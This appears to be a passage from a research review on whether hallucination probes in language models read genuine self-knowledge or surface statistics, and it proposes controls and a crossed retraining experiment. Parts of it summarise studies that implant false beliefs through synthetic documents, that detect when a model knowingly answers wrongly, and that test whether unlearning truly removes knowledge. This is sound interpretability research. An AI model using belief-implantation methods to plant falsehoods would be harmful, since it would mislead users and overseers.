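Matching compares right and wrong answers whose subjects are equally popular, have the same number of tokens and appear at similar places in the text. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) matched on six statistics at once. Their probe distinguished names a model had learned early in training from names it had learned late, and they wanted to know whether it relied on simple statistics, such as the size of the hidden states. They split each statistic into bins, grouped examples by their combination of bins, and discarded examples at random until every group had equal numbers of early and late names.

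They then trained one probe on the balanced data and another on a random subset of the same size, because a smaller training set by itself lowers a probe's score. The two probes scored about the same at most of the last ten token positions, so the statistics explained little of the probes' performance.

A hallucination probe's test data need matching as well. The simplest method is to compare right and wrong answers only within a cell:

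AUROC within cells = Σ (r · w · AUROC of the cell) / Σ (r · w)

Here r and w are the numbers of right and wrong answers in a cell. A probe that reads only the matched properties scores about 0.5. Matching discards data. In the earlier example, where a model knew the answers about 90 of 100 famous people and 10 of 100 obscure ones, the score uses only 1,800 of the 10,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. With five bins each for popularity, token count and position, many of the 125 cells would contain only right or only wrong answers.

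If a probe's score survives matching, its interpretation depends on which properties were matched. Page views measure exposure only roughly, so a familiarity signal can survive matching on them. Matching on training-text counts, such as those Mozafari and colleagues collected, would remove most of that signal, and a probe that still worked would probably be reading something about particular facts. Neither method controls for properties that nobody measured, such as whether a name's spelling looks natural. Researchers can also change position directly by deleting or reordering the earlier text.

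### Two answers to one question

Pairing a right answer with a wrong answer to the same question controls for cues in the question. Lee and colleagues did this with three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of ready-made answers. A linear probe on the last token's hidden state reached an average AUROC of 0.952.

They also tried a much simpler probe, which scores a hidden state by how far it lies along the line from the average right answer to the average wrong one:

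δ = average of wrong answers − average of right answers

score = h · δ

This probe reached 0.834, although δ accounts for less than 3% of the variance in the hidden states. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the hallucination signal as mostly a mean shift, a difference between two averages.

The difference could still come from how the answers are written. Length explains little of it, since length alone gave AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 and adjusting for it changed the probe's score by at most 0.003. But the main comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only the words of the answers. Such a classifier reached 0.966 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, which is not the part used here.

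A pilot experiment gives more reason for doubt. Lee and colleagues applied the paired direction to 817 TruthfulQA answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUROC was 0.477, compared with 0.943 for a probe on the ready-made pairs. The paired direction may encode the style of purpose-written wrong answers. The two tasks may also differ in difficulty, because a model's own errors are statements to which it assigned high probability, whereas it may assign low probability to a ready-made error.

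Using each answer twice removes cues in the answers themselves:

| | Akron | Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| LeBron James was born in | true | false |
| Michael Jordan was born in | false | true |

Every name and every city appears once in a true sentence and once in a false one. A probe that only adds a score for the name to a score for the city ranks exactly two of the four true-false sentence pairs correctly (ignoring ties), whatever the scores are, so its AUROC is 0.5. To do better, a probe must use information about which name goes with which city. It could still be reading a stored association rather than truth, so the false sentences should include some that pair a name with a strongly associated city, such as James with Cleveland.

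### Removing a direction before probing

If popularity has a direction in the hidden states, researchers can delete it and train the probe on what remains. For a direction u of length 1, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h · u) u

Lee and colleagues deleted the mean shift δ from the hidden states, and the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.499. They take this to show that the mean shift is necessary for detection, but the fall follows mathematically from the deletion. Right and wrong training answers now have the same average hidden state, so any linear score has the same average for both. Logistic regression then does best with weights of zero, whether the original signal lay along one direction or a thousand. The score of 0.834 from δ alone is better evidence that a single direction carries much of the signal.

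The same mathematics makes deletion thorough for a correlate with two values, such as famous and obscure, because no linear probe can then recover it from the training data. But deletion can also remove knowledge. In the example with 100 famous and 100 obscure people, suppose the hidden state has one entry for fame and one for knowledge, each equal to 0 or 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The famous people average (1, 0.9) and the obscure people average (0, 0.1). The difference, (1, 0.8), is meant to be the direction for fame, but it also points largely towards knowledge.

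Before the deletion, a probe that reads only the knowledge entry has an AUROC of 0.92. Afterwards, its AUROC is at most 0.64 overall, though it still reaches 0.87 within each group.

Estimating the direction only from people whose birthplaces the model doesn't know would avoid this. The famous and obscure people in that group average (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the deletion removes fame and the score stays at 0.92. In a real model, however, famous people are probably more familiar than obscure ones even when the model doesn't know their birthplaces, so the deletion would remove familiarity too.

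### Teaching a model about new names

The most direct test of self-knowledge is to change what the model knows while keeping the text fixed. Krasheninnikov and colleagues nearly ran the thought experiment about Wilson Brown. They gave 16,000 historical figures random aliases, such as "sjdhf", and split the aliases into six groups. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, using four questions and answers about each figure. They then read the model's hidden states while it processed a new question, such as what an alias means.

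The groups' average hidden states, projected onto one direction, lined up from never seen, through seen in the past, to seen recently. Probes separated the earliest group from the latest with over 90% accuracy on aliases held out of the probes' training, but were at chance on the original model. Because the aliases are random strings, neither fame nor spelling can explain the result. Training on a name evidently changes its hidden state in a consistent way.

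That change may not be familiarity. Retraining on an old group moved it to the "recent" end of the line, and training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 moved it further that way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the distinction between known and unknown entities may be part of a richer record of when the model learned things, or that both may reflect confidence. After 30 more passes over all the groups mixed together, accuracy fell to about 63% but stayed above chance.

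The evidence for individual facts was weaker. In another run, every alias appeared in two successive stages of training, but with different questions in each. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60% of the time, and could no longer do so after mixed training. The experiment tested only when the model learned a fact, so there could still be a signal for whether it learned that fact at all.

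All the aliases came with facts, so these results can't separate recognising a name from knowing something about it. No published study seems to have used a probe to compare names that a model has only seen mentioned with names it has learned facts about. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) has a suitable template for such a study, although its purpose was to measure how training on new facts causes hallucinations. It trains a model on some synthetic facts, holds others back, and reserves a set that the model learns at first but doesn't see in later training.

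The comparison copy also needs training, on equally many articles about other invented people, because learning new facts changes a model in other ways too. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) fine-tuned three models on seven mixtures of facts, from all known to the model to all unknown. Llama 3.1 8B answered 33% of separate questions correctly after training on known facts and 18% after training on unknown ones. Adjusting single sparse autoencoder features restored some of the lost answers, which suggests that the model still held part of that knowledge but could not reliably retrieve it.

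### Teaching a model something false

The same design can show what a truth signal responds to. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on thousands of generated documents that presented a false claim as fact, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. For most claims, probes trained to tell true statements from false ones then classified the false statement as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

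A persuasive system prompt had much the same effect on these probes without any training. A probe's score can therefore change with what the model has just read, which is a good reason to keep the text fixed.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on Llama 3.1 8B, training new probes to separate implanted false claims from true statements. They implanted true claims in the same way so that the probes could not simply detect synthetic training documents. The probes detected most of the false claims, but missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The sentence about Wilson Brown's birth in Dayton resembles the claims the probes missed, since nothing in ordinary training text contradicts it. A truth probe would probably classify it as true in the copy of the model trained on the articles.

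### Checkpoints and unlearning

With a public record of training, researchers can run the experiment on real people instead of invented ones. *LMEnt* (2025) provides language models of up to 1 billion parameters, an index of 400 million entity mentions in their training text, and copies of the models saved every 1,000 training steps. Researchers could choose two people with similar names and popularity, one who appears in the training text before a given step and one who appears after it, and run the same sentences through copies saved before and after that step. Models this small may have learned too few facts for this test.

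Later copies may also recognise more names for reasons unrelated to these people. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which judged recognition from models' answers, found that it rose with later training cutoffs even for people who were famous long before any of those cutoffs. For one group of names linked to DeepSeek-V3, recognition was 0.11 higher in models trained after the names emerged than in earlier models, but the same comparison showed a rise of 0.35 for a control group of established names. A checkpoint study therefore needs control names whose exposure doesn't change between the copies.

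Another control is unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) used hidden states to identify which multiple-choice option a model recognised as correct. The method found the right option 70% to 87% of the time on questions that eight models knew but were instructed to answer wrongly, compared with 28% to 40% on questions they didn't know. After unlearning, recognition fell to the level for questions the model had never known. A self-knowledge signal should fall in this way, although the method reads answer options rather than names.

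However, unlearning may hide knowledge instead of deleting it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders on the hidden states of unlearned models and recovered forgotten answers on held-out data. The paper also notes that a model can fail every multiple-choice question while a decoder can still extract the answers as free text, which may explain the different results. The decoders could have learned some of the facts from their own training data, if it overlaps in content with the held-out data. Either way, a probe whose score doesn't change after unlearning could be reading a public correlate or knowledge that the model still has.

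Unlearning can also change the signal itself. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) trained models to lower their known-entity features and raise their unknown-entity features for names such as Stephen King. The models then recalled fewer facts about those people. Because the training changed the features directly, the change can't show that they track knowledge, but the loss of recall suggests that recognition helps a model retrieve facts. Methods that only suppress answers left the names' internal representations largely intact, so a known-entity feature may stay active for a name after the model stops giving facts about it.

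### What each reading predicts

The table gives the expected result for a probe that reads only one of the four signals. The expected result for the paired answers assumes that both are equally familiar to the model.

| Control | Public correlate | Entity familiarity | Fact-level knowledge signal | Truth signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label for each entity, new entities in the test | chance | chance | chance | chance |
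| Scoring within popularity cells | chance if it reads popularity | above chance | above chance | above chance |
| Two answers to one question | chance unless the answers differ in form | chance | chance | above chance |
| Deleting a popularity direction | chance if it reads popularity | falls | falls in part | may fall in part |
| Same text, one copy taught the fact | same score in both copies | differs | differs | differs, and depends on the claim |

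Only the last row gives a public correlate a different prediction from each form of self-knowledge without relying on a list of measured correlates.

### A crossed experiment

Suppose researchers invent 400 people and randomly split them into two equal groups. Copy A of a model trains on articles about group 1, and copy B on equally many articles about group 2. For half of each group, the articles give the person's birthplace. For the other half, they mention the name equally often, in team lists for example, but give no facts about the person. Both copies then process the same sentences about all 400 people.

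One probe scores both copies. Researchers should train it beforehand, on the original model's ordinary answers, so that it can't learn to detect the new training. Dingeto likewise fitted a direction on an original model and applied it to an altered one. If A₁ is the probe's average score for copy A on group 1, and so on, the crossed difference is

D = ½ [(B₁ − A₁) + (A₂ − B₂)]

A higher score means a claim is more likely to be wrong, according to the probe. Suppose group 1 has longer names, and a probe that responds to name length gives group 1 an average score of 0.7 and group 2 an average of 0.6. These scores are the same in both copies, so D is 0. If copy B's scores are all higher by the same amount, that difference also cancels. A probe that responds to familiarity might score 0.2 when a copy has seen text about the person and 0.8 when it has not, which gives a D of 0.6.

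The next table extends this to three kinds of sentence. Its numbers are all invented and assume scores of 0.2 when a signal favours the claim, 0.8 when it counts against it, and 0.5 when a truth signal has no information about the claim.

| What the probe reads | Birthplace taught, sentence gives that city | Name only mentioned | Birthplace taught, sentence gives another city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public correlate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
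| Entity familiarity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fact-level knowledge signal | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Truth signal | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

A probe that reads a mixture would give values in between. Values of 0.35, 0.25 and 0.35, for example, would suggest that it reads mostly familiarity and some fact-level knowledge. The experiment needn't be large. If the difference between the two copies' scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 across people, 200 people per column give a standard error of about 0.03.

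The truth row holds only if the signal measures agreement with what the model has stored. A strict truth signal would flag every sentence in both copies, because none of these people exist, and so would be indistinguishable from a public correlate. Using real people whom the model has never read about would avoid this problem.

Recency is harder to rule out, since each copy has recently read about its own group. Training both copies on the same ordinary text afterwards should weaken any recency signal. Teaching some names early and others late would show how much of that signal remains.

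The design resembles Ashuach and colleagues' tests on questions where two models disagree, but here the researchers randomly assign what each copy of the model learns. Topic, difficulty and grading errors can then correlate with one copy's knowledge only by chance.

### A minimum set of baselines for long text

Few groups will retrain a language model to test a probe, but cheaper comparisons can narrow down what a long-text probe reads. A paper that reports one should include at least these:

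- A classifier that sees only the text up to the end of each entity, trained on the same labels. It estimates how much a reader without access to the model could predict, much as the question-only predictor of Seo and colleagues does for short answers.
- Popularity, token count, token rarity and position, separately and in one combined classifier. Testing them separately shows which one a probe might be using.
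- Random token scores under the same span-max rule. This baseline measures how much AUROC entity length alone produces.
- The same probe on the vectors that enter the first layer. At that point the model hasn't retrieved anything, so the score reflects which tokens the text contains.
- The same probe on another model of similar size that reads the same text. If it does as well, the score isn't evidence of anything specific to the model that wrote the answer. Where possible, researchers should also report the entities that only one of the two models knows.
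- Scores within bands of popularity and length, with the number of right and wrong claims in each. An overall AUROC can hide missed errors about famous people.
- Hand-checked labels for a sample of obscure entities. These would show whether the annotator's labels are biased against obscurity.
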